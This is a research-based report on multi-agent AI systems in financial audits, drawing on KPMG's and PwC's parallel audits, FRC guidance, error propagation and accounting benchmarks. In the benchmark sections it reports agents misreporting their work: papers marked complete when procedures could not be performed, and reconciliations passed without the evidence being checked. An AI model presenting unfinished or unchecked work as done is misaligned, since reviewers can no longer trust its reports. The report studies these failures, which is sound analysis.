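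KPMG's UK firm has since tested a larger system in a parallel audit, which it ran alongside a conventional audit and did not rely on. The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026) reports that the firm used more than 100 agents on the accounts of a FTSE 250 company. Staff set the agents' objectives and gave them information about the business and previous audits. Agents working on different parts of the audit interacted autonomously and could suggest next steps. KPMG did not explain whether they could also start those steps. That ability is the main difference between an orchestrator that plans and one that advises.

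### What passes between the steps

Agents can send each other ordinary prose, but software has difficulty checking it. Designers therefore often use schemas, which are rules about the form and content of a message. An input schema sets out what a component must receive, and an output schema sets out what it must return. In the FRC's examples, outputs might have to follow a certain format, fall within plausible ranges, cite their sources or be numerically consistent.

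One of the 180 payments is £31,800 to a maintenance contractor on 22 April. The invoice is for £26,500 of repairs plus £5,300 of value added tax (VAT). A company that can reclaim the VAT would normally accrue only the £26,500. If the extraction agent passes on £31,800 in a single field called "amount", the next component may search the accruals for the wrong number and report the liability as missing even though the company had recorded it. A better schema would have separate fields for the net amount, the VAT and the total, and require the first two to add up to the third.

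| Step | Component | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the invoice | Search tool, directed by a model as researcher | A stable identifier for the invoice and the payment to which it relates |
| Extract its fields | Document reader | Supplier; invoice date of 14 April; net £26,500, VAT £5,300, total £31,800; description "press repairs, 3–21 March"; location of each field on the page |
| Determine the service period | Model as reasoner | 3–21 March, before the year end, with a citation to the description |
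| Compare with accruals | Ordinary matching software | No accrual found for this supplier or for £26,500 |
| Draft a conclusion | Model as writer | "Apparently unrecorded: £26,500", with links to the payment, the invoice and the search of the accruals |

A critic or an auditor can use the identifier and the page locations to go back to the original invoice. In the FRC's contract review example, the system divides and indexes the contracts before the model reads them, so that the model can cite an exact place. The FRC considers a model less likely to invent something when it has to cite a source.

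Some experimental evidence supports using structured formats. *EAIR* (2026) tested an agent that looked for faults in the recorded work of other agents. The researchers planted a fault in 44 of 100 records, and the agent found all 44. When the agent followed a structured audit procedure, 80 of its 81 findings cited steps that a program could locate in the record. With a simple free-text prompt, only 42 of the same model's 87 findings did. The program checked only whether a cited step existed, not whether it supported the finding.

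### Permissions, connections and stored state

A system also needs rules about what its agents can do, which the FRC calls scope and authority boundary rules. They can specify which tools an agent may use, when it may repeat a step and when it needs a person's permission. In the payments example, agents might be allowed to read invoices and the accruals list but not change them, and might need an auditor's approval before writing to a supplier. Other rules cover what the system does when something goes wrong, such as when it should stop or refer the problem to a person.

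KPMG recommends that companies give each agent the least access it needs, make its actions traceable and be able to shut it down. It also asks whether each agent has its own user ID. If the agents share one account, the record may not show which agent opened an invoice.

PwC has described similar controls in agent OS. Administrators set access rules for agents, tools and workflows, and these rules apply across cloud providers. Customer-built tools run in isolation, with no access to the public internet and with limits on computing resources. These features may not apply to PwC's own audit agents.

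Agents often reach tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which standardises how they exchange information with other systems about inputs, outputs and capabilities. Without it, developers may have to write a separate connection for each combination of agent and tool. On PwC's platform, a tool registered as an MCP server is available to any agent with permission to use it, and the platform authenticates, authorises and logs each interaction. In the payments example, the agent that retrieves invoices could use MCP to request the contractor's April invoice from the document store. The protocol helps put the request and reply in a form both systems can process, but it cannot verify that the invoice is genuine.

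The system also has to store its state, a record of what it has done and what remains. The FRC suggests requiring the system to record its current state, its goal and its key intermediate outputs, so that components stay on task. The orchestrator that lost the date from its summary could have recovered it from such a record.

Stored state also lets a long process resume after an interruption. Microsoft's framework can save checkpoints for this purpose. If the search for unrecorded liabilities stopped after 97 payments, the system could continue with the remaining 83. The team would want to know whether the firm had updated the model in between, because the two groups of payments would then have gone through slightly different tests.

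### What reaches the audit file

In the hypothetical search, the agents report that the company correctly recorded 168 of the 180 items. Some of these are costs of the old year with a matching accrual, while others relate to April or May and correctly have none. Another eight items, worth a combined £212,000 net, are apparently unrecorded. The agents refer the remaining four to an auditor.

The company may have included the eight in its accounts in a way that the matching software did not recognise, such as a single estimated accrual of £150,000 for all repairs in March. An auditor would ask the company about each one and obtain evidence for the answers. The team would then add any real omissions to the other errors that it compares with its materiality of £500,000.

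The agents referred the other four because they lacked the information or the authority to reach a conclusion. Two have no invoice in the document store. The third has an invoice for work from 15 March to 14 April that does not divide the cost between the two months, and the designers did not authorise the agents to estimate the split. In the fourth, the name on the invoice differs from the name of the company that received the payment.

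By default, an auditor receives 12 payments as problems and 168 as completed tests. The auditor may also examine some or all of the 168, depending on where the firm has placed its control points and what kind of review it requires.

The audit file does not need to contain every message between the agents, but it does have to show what the team tested, how and with what result. For this search, the working paper would probably include:

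- the source of the list of 1,200 payments and how the team checked that it was complete;
- the £10,000 threshold and the reason for leaving out the other 1,020 payments;
- the invoice, service period, accrual comparison and conclusion for each of the 180;
- the client's explanations for the eight apparent omissions, the evidence for them and the final error, if any;
- how an auditor resolved the four referred cases;
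- the use of an AI tool, the reasons it was suitable and who reviewed its work.

The closest official model is the FRC's contract review example, in which the auditor records on the file that the team used an AI-enabled tool, how the team's circumstances met the criteria for using it, which contracts the tool selected and why, and the testing that followed. The firm keeps its other documentation about the tool centrally. That tool only selects contracts for later substantive testing, whereas the agents in the payments example do much of the testing themselves, so the file would need to contain more of what they found.

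It is less clear where the detailed logs belong. The Irish Times reported that the system in KPMG's parallel audit recorded the agents' interactions with documents down to individual characters and timestamps. PwC (2026) says that agent OS can show agents' actions, human interventions and their downstream effects in one view. Such logs could help an auditor find out exactly what happened to a payment, but running five steps on each of 180 payments produces at least 900 entries.

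A complete log can still be difficult to review because, as Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER*, the reviewer has to work out which actions matter for a particular conclusion. Their system keeps the original records but groups them and links each claim to the actions, documents and checks that support it. They demonstrated it on data analysis and coding, where the supporting material differs from audit evidence. In the payments example, a similar system would let a senior go directly from "Apparently unrecorded: £26,500" to the invoice, the repair dates and the search that found no accrual.

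## How do errors arise and spread between agents?

In the search for unrecorded liabilities, an error can start in one model's output, such as a misread invoice, or in the way components pass work to each other. The FRC treats these as separate risks because a system can produce a wrong result even when every component works properly.

### Errors in one model's output

The FRC sorts the faults in a language model's output into five categories. The audit examples below are hypothetical.

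| Fault | Meaning | Audit example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model makes up information | A draft working paper cites a delivery note that does not exist |
| Omission | The output lacks information it should include | A summary of board minutes leaves out a lawsuit |
| Distortion | The output misrepresents meaning, emphasis or implications | "The company expects to renew its bank loan" becomes "the company has renewed its bank loan" |
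| Faulty reasoning | The conclusion is illogical or lacks support | An agent concludes that goods arrived because a manager approved the invoice |
| Inconsistency | The output contradicts itself, or contradicts earlier output without a reason | A working paper dates a repair to March but treats it as an April cost |

The FRC traces these faults to basic limits of language models, such as their lack of real understanding and their dependence on training data.

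The invented delivery note is easier to find than the lawsuit left out of the summary of the board minutes. Anyone who looks for the note will discover that it doesn't exist, but nothing in the summary would prompt a reader to look for the lawsuit.

In a workflow, the next component uses the faulty output as its input. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that an error can travel down the whole chain if nothing checks it. *MAESTRO* (2026) tested multi-agent systems and found that faulty runs often finish without a clear error signal. The search could therefore report 180 completed payments when some of the conclusions are wrong.

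### Errors between components

The FRC describes three risks that come from combining components: amplification, information distortion and interface failure.

Amplification means that a small error grows as other components process it. Suppose an agent tests a sample of expenses worth £50,000 and misreads an invoice for £6,400 as £5,400. It reports that the company overstated the expense by £1,000, which is 2% of the sample. Auditors project the errors in a representative sample onto all the items it represents. If the sample came from expenses of £10 million, the next component would calculate a likely overstatement of £200,000, equal to 40% of the manufacturer's materiality.

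Information can also become distorted in small steps that each seem reasonable. Suppose the client's finance manager writes that the haulier probably moved the goods in late March, but nobody can find the delivery note. One agent shortens this to "client believes goods moved in late March". Another writes "goods moved in late March, per client" in the working paper, and the orchestrator's overview lists a March expense with no exceptions. Someone reading the overview can't tell that the delivery note is missing, which was the reason to ask for more evidence.

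An interface failure occurs when components do not communicate as intended. Data may fail to transfer, or two components may interpret it differently. A British supplier would write 3 April 2026 as 03/04/2026, but a tool that expects American dates would read this as 4 March and could record the invoice in the previous financial year.

*MASLab* (2025) measured one kind of interface failure. In the AgentVerse framework, a model first has to propose a set number of agents in a prescribed format. With a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, format errors accounted for about 22% to 57% of failures on three sets of test questions. *MASLab* examined this case because it was an outlier, and newer models are probably better at following formats. Such a format error at least stops the system from giving an answer, whereas the misread date would produce a plausible one.

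### How an orchestrator's goal can drift

An orchestrator can distort its own instructions during a long task. After it has coordinated work on 100 payments, the instructions, the agents' replies and its own notes may no longer fit in its context window. The system can make room by replacing older text with a summary, and later by summarising that summary. The FRC warns that this repeated compression can change the meaning of the original goal. For example:

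- **Original goal:** Find goods and services received by 31 March that the company has not recorded. Refer any with unclear dates to an auditor.
- **After one summary:** Find unrecorded costs from before 31 March. Refer unclear cases.
- **After two summaries:** Find unrecorded invoices from before 31 March.

An agent following the last version would ignore the £26,500 press repair, because the contractor finished the work in March but dated the invoice 14 April. It would also have no instruction to refer unclear cases. The agents would have tested the first and last payments against different goals, and the final overview might not show when the goal changed.

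The orchestrator may not detect the drift, because it compares the results with its current version of the goal. The FRC suggests adding a step that tests the final output against the original goal. For this to work, the system must keep the original wording where compression cannot alter it.

The orchestrator can also introduce errors when it combines results. According to the FRC, it may invent a conclusion and attribute it to another component. A count would still show 180 conclusions, so to catch this error the system would have to compare each one with what the agent returned.

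### How many of the 180 payments would contain an error?

Even a low error rate adds up over several steps. Suppose each of the five steps is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, so that one error does not make another more or less likely. The chance of at least one error in a payment is then:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

About 9 of the 180 payments (4.9%) would contain an error. The chance of completing all 900 steps without an error would be about 1 in 8,500. If each step were right 99.9% of the time, about one payment would contain an error, and at 95%, about 41 would. These accuracy rates are assumptions, not measurements of any firm's agents.

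An error in one step does not always lead to a wrong conclusion. An agent may misread the invoice date but still get the repair dates right. Two errors can also cancel out. An agent might wrongly assign an April repair to March, and the software might then match it to an accrual for a different repair. The agents would then be right only by accident when they concluded that the company had left nothing out.

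Later steps catch some errors too. If an agent misreads a supplier's name, the software may find no matching accrual and report the payment as apparently unrecorded, which an auditor would then investigate. Errors that make a payment seem normal are more likely to go unnoticed, because the payment stays among the completed tests.

The bigger problem with the calculation is that many errors have a common cause, such as a badly worded prompt template that the workflow engine uses for every payment. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool is prompted to evaluate a company's controls one by one, with no instruction to look for weaknesses they share. The tool could evaluate every control correctly and still overstate how well the controls work together.

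The same average can therefore result from very different risks. If errors were independent and averaged about nine per search, most searches would have between 3 and 15 affected payments. If instead a bad instruction spoiled all 180 payments in 4.9% of searches and the other searches had no errors, the average would still be about nine.

*Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) aims to show that failures within a given multi-agent system are often limited and recurring. If this is true of audit agents, a firm can use past failures to diagnose new ones, but the same failure could also appear in many audits that use the same agents.

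### Can other agents catch the errors?

A critic agent may repeat the mistakes of the agent it reviews if both use the same model. Suppose a contractor bills for "Q1 maintenance" under a contract that defines quarters by the manufacturer's financial year, so Q1 means April to June. A model that defaults to calendar quarters will read Q1 as January to March and report a missing accrual. When the same model reviews that answer, it may misread Q1 in the same way and approve it. Prompting for a check of every date might help, but the critic would still need to see the contract. If the first agent passes on only the invoice, even a better model may lack the information it needs.

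Shared mistakes can make a critic much less useful than its average accuracy suggests. A critic that catches 80% of errors in general would miss about two of nine incorrect payments. But if six of the nine come from the misunderstanding about quarters, and the critic catches only 10% of those and 80% of the rest, it would miss about six.

Using a different model should reduce this problem but may not remove it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a paper about AI agents in financial markets, cites a study of more than 350 language models that found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The paper attributes the agreement to shared architectures. Its own analysis of markets shows that errors shared by many agents do not average out as more agents join.

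A system can also repeat a step several times and take the most common answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes this kind of redundancy to make agents reliable. If three independent attempts are each right 99% of the time, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03%. Repeating all five steps this way would reduce the expected number of affected payments from about nine to 0.3.

Comparing three answers from the model works well for catching random errors, such as a digit the model misreads once in a hundred attempts. It is much less effective for the Q1 invoice, because the model may make the same assumption all three times. An auditor who sees three matching answers could then become more confident in a wrong conclusion.

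Errors can also arise when agents discuss their answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found substantive evidence. These are individual cases, so they do not show how often either problem occurs.

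Rule-based validators are programs that check whether an output meets fixed conditions, such as those in an output schema. A validator does not share a language model's weaknesses, but it can only apply the rules its designers wrote. Designers would struggle to write a rule that works out the date of a contractor's "final visit of the spring programme", but those who know about the problem with quarters could write one that sends every invoice with a quarterly service period to an auditor.

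The FRC recommends placing reviews at the right points in the workflow, because an error missed early can multiply and force the system to redo much of the work. It also recommends removing unnecessary steps. Under the 99% assumption, cutting the workflow from five steps to four would reduce affected payments from about nine to seven. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that interactions can cause failures that no single component shows, so somebody has to check the system as a whole as well as each step.

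### What studies of failed runs have found

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and their colleagues (2025) examined records of multi-agent systems at work. They first analysed 150 runs with expert annotators and identified 14 kinds of failure. They then used a language model to label 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%.

The researchers grouped the failures into three categories. Problems with system design, such as agents not following the task's instructions, made up 44.2%. Misalignment between agents, such as one agent ignoring another's input, made up 32.3%. The remaining 23.5% involved poor checking of the results.

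The failure rates are weak evidence about current audit platforms, because the researchers tested general-purpose frameworks with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. The breakdown into categories is also approximate, because a model labelled most of the failures. When *MAESTRO* used three additional models to judge failures, the models sometimes disagreed about the cause even with the same information. Cemri and Pan argue that better models alone will not prevent all these failures, because some come from how designers organise the system.

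Two studies from 2026 place more emphasis on checking. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to agents doing diagnostic investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, an agent approved an incorrect output in 66% of failed runs, compared with 14% of successful ones. Some difference is expected because a run that ends in a wrong answer has often passed a check that should have stopped it.

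*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analysed 3,211 runs in which agents communicated over several rounds and produced incorrect results. It found that these runs failed less because of isolated first errors than because agents did not repair errors, verify results or reach sound agreement. The study did not include successful runs, so it cannot show how often the same communication problems occurred in them.

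### A controlled comparison, including a finance task

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a single agent would do better than a multi-agent system, which studies of failed runs cannot show. They compared a single agent with four kinds of multi-agent system in 260 configurations, using nine models and six sets of tasks. All the systems had the same tools and prompts, and their computing budgets were matched.

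The finance task had 50 questions on subjects such as company earnings and financial metrics. Each would typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. Another task required agents to make objects in the game Minecraft by following steps in the right order. The table shows the average share of tasks that each kind of system completed.

| System | How it works | Finance | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
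| Single agent | One agent does everything | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them | About 55% | 17.0% |
| Decentralised | Agents debate their answers with each other | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator coordinates agents that can also contact each other | 60.4% | 34.6% |

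The finance questions suited a team of agents because one could read regulatory filings while another looked at news or the company's operations. Even the independent system, whose agents didn't check each other's work, did far better than the single agent, so much of the improvement came without checking. The centralised system did best but still failed on more than a third of the questions.

In the Minecraft task, each step depended on the one before, and the agents used much of their limited budget on coordination. The search for unrecorded liabilities has features of both tasks. Agents can work on different payments at the same time, but the five steps for each payment have to happen in order. The results therefore give clearer support for dividing the payments among agents than for giving each step to a different agent.

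Kim and colleagues also examined the types of error across all six sets of tasks. Failures to use information from earlier in the task fell from 15.8–25.2% in the baseline to 8.3% with a centralised system. Numerical errors fell less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%, and in the hybrid system they rose to 26.4% as rounding errors spread between agents. This supports the FRC's advice to leave calculations to ordinary software.

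Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised systems 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in wrong answers. Measured by the share of tasks that failed, they put the error rate of multi-agent systems at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. On the finance questions, the centralised system failed less often than the single agent (36.9% against 65.1%).

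The researchers also tried mixing models on a web research task. Centralised systems with mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than systems that used only the stronger model. Most of the mixed systems combined a strong model with a weaker one from the same company, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a strong critic from another company would catch more errors.

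The best models in the main experiment were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A follow-up on the web research task used GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models. Newer models have since surpassed all of these. Of the follow-up's 15 comparisons with the earlier findings, 11 agreed fully and two partly. One difference was that with both Gemini 3 models, independent agents no longer did worse than a single agent.

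The study's best-supported finding is that adding agents brings little or no benefit once a single agent can complete more than about 45% of the tasks. As models improve, more audit tasks may pass that threshold. The control points between steps may then become a stronger reason than accuracy to divide the work among agents.

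## How well do agents perform on real accounting and audit work?

Each finance question in Kim and colleagues' experiment would take an expert half an hour at most. An audit team spends weeks or months on one set of accounts, asks the client for missing documents and changes its plans as it learns more. KPMG's parallel audit is the closest public test of agents on such work, but KPMG has released few of the results. Researchers have published much better measurements of agents' performance on single working papers and bookkeeping tasks.

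### KPMG's Project Exponential

KPMG's UK firm ran the parallel audit in 2026 under the code name Project Exponential. A team built the agents in four months. According to The Irish Times, two partners and a director worked with senior managers and junior staff to build and run them. The newspaper reported more than 100 agents, while *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans in FTSE 250* (Ingham, 2026) reported "dozens".

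After staff briefed them, the agents gathered and analysed data, documented the work and drafted conclusions. Staff checked this work periodically and challenged the conclusions, and an audit partner signed off the experimental audit.

Cath Burnet, the firm's head of audit, said the agents' audit aligned with the conventional one "in most cases." She also said the agents went much deeper than the human team in several cases and sometimes asked better questions. She attributed the deeper insights to how quickly agents can read large datasets.

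In one area, an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents, and a person had to intervene. KPMG did not say how the failure was discovered. The agent may have reported that it could not find a match, in which case the system worked roughly as its designers would want. But if it reported a wrong match that an employee happened to notice, similar errors could have gone unnoticed elsewhere.

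KPMG plans to extend the project to as many as 20 larger audits and hopes eventually to offer AI-based audits to clients. Burnet said the technology was not yet available at the scale needed for thousands of audits, and that few companies had "clean" enough data. The company in the trial may therefore have had tidier records than most. Burnet does not expect AI ever to run an audit, because she believes reaching a conclusion requires human judgement.

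### What KPMG has not disclosed

KPMG declined to give the exact size of the team. It said there were clear opportunities to save time but would not say whether these would reduce its fees. ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* notes that the firm did not respond to a request for more details before publication. The FRC received a high-level overview of the experiment. The press reports leave out:

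- how many errors the agents made, and how many of these staff corrected;
- how many hours staff spent preparing data, checking the agents' work and resolving problems;
- whether the accounts contained misstatements, and whether either audit missed any;
- how often the agents reported a problem that did not exist;
- what the better questions were, and whether the answers changed any conclusion.

Without these details, agreement "in most cases" is weak evidence of quality, because most items in most audits are correct. Suppose an audit tests 1,000 items and 20 are misstated. A program that marked every item as correct would agree with a perfect audit on 98% of them but find no misstatements.

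The agents also had information from previous audits. This was realistic, since a conventional team normally has last year's file too. But if an earlier team had misunderstood one of the company's contracts, both audits could have repeated the mistake and produced matching results.

The better questions may be the more interesting result. An agent that asks why a customer returned half its orders in April, when nobody on the human team had noticed the returns, could uncover a problem with March's revenue. But agents can also produce many questions, and someone has to read them all to find the good ones.

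### PwC's parallel audits

Andy Hammond, PwC's global assurance leader, told the Financial Times that the firm has run several parallel audits to test AI extensively without relying on it. The article, which The Irish Times carried, contains no results from these audits. It describes KPMG's trial as the first use of AI across all phases of a large UK audit, so PwC's audits may have covered fewer phases, smaller companies or other countries.

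PwC Australia has piloted a new platform on five audit clients and aims to use it on all its audits by 2028. The firm wants agents to assess risks, design the audit plan and test balances and controls together, with auditors involved. PwC does not describe the pilot as a parallel audit, so its auditors may have relied on some of the agents' work.

### What a fair comparison would need

To compare agents with a conventional team, an evaluator would have to know which items in the accounts were wrong. The evaluator could copy a company's records, plant misstatements in the copy, and have the agents and the team audit it separately. Assessors would examine the two audit files without knowing who produced them, count the misstatements each side missed and the false alarms it raised, and total the time people spent on each audit.

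The figures below are invented, but they show why the evaluator would need all these measurements.

| Measure | Agents and their supervisors | Conventional team |
|---|---|---|
| Misstatements found, out of 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Correct items reported as wrong, out of 980 | 98 | 10 |
| Staff hours to prepare, run and check the tests | 120 | 200 |
| Staff hours to resolve false alarms, at one hour each | 98 | 10 |
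| Total staff hours | 218 | 210 |

Here the agents find more misstatements and seem to save 80 hours, but checking their false alarms takes up all the time saved. The total also excludes the time spent building the agents, which a firm could spread over many audits.

Even the agents' lead in misstatements found could be due to chance. If they find 18 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. For a team that finds 16, the range is about 56% to 94%. KPMG's further audits could narrow these ranges if the firm planted misstatements in copies of the clients' records.

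Planted misstatements are also an imperfect test of fraud detection, because the person who plants them will tend to choose errors that are easy to define, whereas a manager who commits fraud tries to make the documents agree. An evaluator could add old accounts in which investigators later found fraud, but a language model's training data may include reports of those cases.

### Completing audit working papers

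*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements so far of how current models perform on audit work. The benchmark has six invented companies, with an average of 179 files each. Auditors spent more than 1,100 hours helping to build and check it. Some of the researchers worked for Modus Audit, which supported the study and supplied its data on past audits.

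In 45 of the tasks, an agent receives the client's records, the audit plan, the assessed risks and a blank working paper that lists the procedures to perform. It must find the evidence, carry out the tests and write the conclusions, much as a junior auditor would. The researchers ran each of eleven models eight times on each task. Every run used a single agent with one tool for executing commands, so the results do not show how a platform with an orchestrator and many agents would perform.

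Software graded each working paper on about ten points that auditors had chosen, with another language model judging answers that could take several forms. A paper passed only if it met every point that applied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best in the main comparison. It met 95.8% of the points, but only 69.2% of its papers passed. The two figures are consistent, because an agent that gets each of ten points right 96% of the time, with independent errors, would fail on about a third of its papers (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34).

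Results varied far more between types of work. The pass rates below are averages across all eleven models. The manual times are estimates from auditors who worked on the project.

| Working paper | Papers passed | Estimated manual time | Median agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of journal entries | 94.5% | 2–4 hours | 7 minutes |
| Accounts payable | 68.2% | 4–6 hours | 9 minutes |
| Cash | 56.1% | 3–5 hours | 8 minutes |
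| Fixed assets | 54.2% | 2–4 hours | 8 minutes |
| Debt | 52.1% | 3–5 hours | 8 minutes |
| Testing of risky journal entries | 16.9% | 6–10 hours | 12 minutes |
| Revenue | 7.6% | 8–12 hours | 10 minutes |
| Accounts receivable | 4.2% | 6–10 hours | 12 minutes |

Claude Opus 5.5 met every graded point in accounts payable, the money a company owes its suppliers. That area is the closest to the expense testing for which KPMG first introduced agents in Clara. Agents did worst on the three types of paper that take auditors longest, so the work with the most time to save is also the most likely to need correction. The time estimates exclude a senior's review and any rework.

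Models can do better if they spend longer on a task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 43.6% of papers at medium reasoning effort, the setting the researchers used for most models. At the maximum setting it passed 71.1%, more than any model in the main comparison, but the average time per paper rose from 8 minutes to 25 and the average cost from $2.96 to $8.27. Several hours of an auditor's time cost far more than $8.27, so a firm would probably choose the maximum setting, and the main comparison may understate the results the firm could get.

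### Do the agents fail at random?

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 20 of the 45 tasks in all eight attempts, another 19 in some attempts, and the remaining six in none. Its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. If every attempt at every task had had the same 69% chance of passing, it would have passed only about two tasks all eight times (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Taking the most common answer from several runs might help with some of the 19 tasks it passed inconsistently, but not with the six it never passed.

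When auditors examined the completed papers, they found four recurring kinds of error. Huang and colleagues report that agents:

- changed one part of a paper without considering the effect on another, such as a column total;
- looked only at the most obvious document, such as a summary of shipments around the year end, when the full shipping log had the missing detail;
- accepted a document prepared by the client when better evidence was available, such as a cash receipts report instead of a bank statement;
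- completed a procedure with whatever information they had, instead of recording that they could not perform it as designed.

An agent with the last habit might accept the March haulage expense without a delivery note, and the working paper would look finished.

Agents also wrote too much about how they reached an answer and were less clear about what the evidence showed. They tended to write in sentence fragments and to format spreadsheet cells badly. These problems slow a senior's review and would make a blind comparison harder, because assessors could probably guess which file came from the agents.

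In the benchmark's other 45 tasks, agents had to review and correct a completed working paper. Each paper came from a randomly chosen model in the first experiment, and 13 of the 45 already met every graded point. That number rose to 28 after Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the papers, but only to 15 after GPT-6 Astra reviewed them at medium effort. All ten models tested raised the average score, though some papers got worse. Review by an agent can therefore help, but even the best reviewer left 17 papers with at least one graded error.

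The study does not give an accuracy rate for human auditors on the same tasks because too few auditors completed the papers and their experience varied. A junior might also fail some of these papers, so a pass rate of 69% does not show whether an agent does better or worse than the person it would replace.

The benchmark is also easier than a real audit in one respect. Its graders skip parts of a paper for which the documents are missing or inconsistent, to avoid penalising agents for flaws in the invented records. Real auditors spend much of their time on those parts, asking the client for another document or an explanation.

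### Closing the books

Agents did much worse on a benchmark of everyday accounting. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks from the month-end close of ten invented companies. The tasks included reconciling accounts, posting transactions and calculating accruals. The AI company Mercor built the benchmark with Ramp, which has its own accounting agent. Forty-two accounting experts wrote and solved the tasks.

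The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent, but it completed only about four tasks (2.6%) correctly in all eight attempts. Of the 160 tasks, 93 were never fully solved by any model.

These figures probably understate how agents would do on ordinary bookkeeping. The researchers deliberately kept sets of tasks on which three leading models had scored badly. The prompts were also short and did not explain methods a competent accountant would know, whereas the audit working papers in *FinancialAuditBench* set out each procedure. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, have come out since the July 2026 tests.

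In one part of the study, an agent could start other agents and give them smaller tasks. Across eight models, this setup raised the average score by only 1.2 percentage points. Without one model, Grok 4.5, the gain was 0.3 points. This is a limited test of multi-agent systems, because the additional agents could only read documents and the main agent did all the writing.

The kinds of error help explain why additional agents brought only a small benefit. The researchers classified 74 failures by the three best models. Reasoning errors made up 59% to 79% of each model's failures, and none of the 74 came from misuse of a tool. Additional agents can help find documents, but the models often had the right documents already. In one task, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted to a particular use.

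In another failure, a reconciliation succeeded even though the accounts were wrong. A law firm had recorded $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as an expense. It had advanced the money on a client's behalf, so it should have recorded the fees as an asset. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, compared the firm's list of such advances with the ledger account for them. Both showed zero, so the model reported that they agreed and that the ledger needed no adjustment. It had not opened the document that set out which costs the firm could recover.

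Penrose, an AI research team in New York, published an earlier benchmark, AccountingBench, in 2025. According to Benchek and colleagues, agents closed the books of one software company, and Penrose compared the results with a human accountant's. The test used a year of the company's real financial records. An early mistake can last in such a test because each month's closing balances become the next month's opening balances. If an agent records a £10,000 payment twice in February, the cash balance will still be £10,000 too low in December unless someone corrects it.

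Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* says the results suggest that popular models were not suited to accurate accounting. Newer models have since overtaken the ones Penrose tested, and results from a single company give little idea of how much performance varies between businesses.

### Explaining errors and detecting fraud

*AuditFraudBench* (2026) tests judgement more directly, using published company reports, later corrections to them, and SEC enforcement documents. Models have to identify what really drove a company's reported performance, detect misleading explanations by its managers, and classify the type of fraud. Current models had difficulty combining the figures, the managers' account and the way the fraud worked. However, the test gives models a fixed set of text, so they can't ask for more evidence as a suspicious auditor could.

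*Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) combined real financial statements from large US companies with invented transactions. Models could identify errors in the statements when given the transaction data, but were much worse at explaining the errors or citing the relevant accounting standard. In the published version, *AuditBench*, they also struggled to carry out a complete audit and correct the statements. Older models did even worse on some specialised tasks. In *FinAuditing* (2025), GPT-4o had a hit rate of 9% on one of the tests of structured company filings.

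Those two studies are poor evidence about current agents because they tested outdated models and gave them questions to answer instead of tools and a goal. But an audit file has to show why the team reached its conclusion, so the ability to explain an error is still worth testing separately from the ability to find one.

### Evidence from accountants at work

Benchmarks test agents working alone, but most accountants who use AI use it as an assistant and check its output. Choi and Xie's Stanford survey of 277 accountants (*Journal of Accounting Research*, 2026), cited by Benchek and colleagues, found that AI improved the quality of the accountants' work. The accountants also worried about data security and job stability.

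A survey can show how accountants experience these tools, but accountants can misjudge their own accuracy, and they can't report AI mistakes they overlook. The survey also covered accounting in general, and an assistant that helps a bookkeeper classify expenses may be less useful to an auditor deciding whether a client's explanation is true.

Audit firms could collect better evidence of how well agents perform, because they hold the files from thousands of audits. But Raconteur reports that a 2025 review by the Financial Reporting Council found that none of the six largest UK accounting firms had a formal process to monitor or quantify how AI affected audit quality, though all six had adopted it widely. Akber Datoo, who runs a data consultancy, told the magazine that without clear measures it was hard to know whether AI was improving audits or only making them more complex.

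Since then, the FRC has published its guidance on generative and agentic AI, and KPMG and PwC have begun running parallel audits. These trials let the firms compare the agents' work with a conventional audit, but the press reports about them contain no measure of audit quality. EY says it tests its agents for accuracy before release, which is useful but narrower than measuring audit quality. For example, an agent could read the dates on invoices perfectly and still make audits worse if auditors stopped asking for the delivery notes.

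## What human review is kept, and at which points?

In *FinancialAuditBench*, even the best models made at least one graded error in about three of every ten working papers. A firm that uses such agents has to decide who reviews their work, when, and how much of the evidence the reviewer opens. The FRC's guidance of March 2026 gives the most detailed public advice on these decisions. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), no other audit regulator had published guidance on generative and agentic AI in audits.

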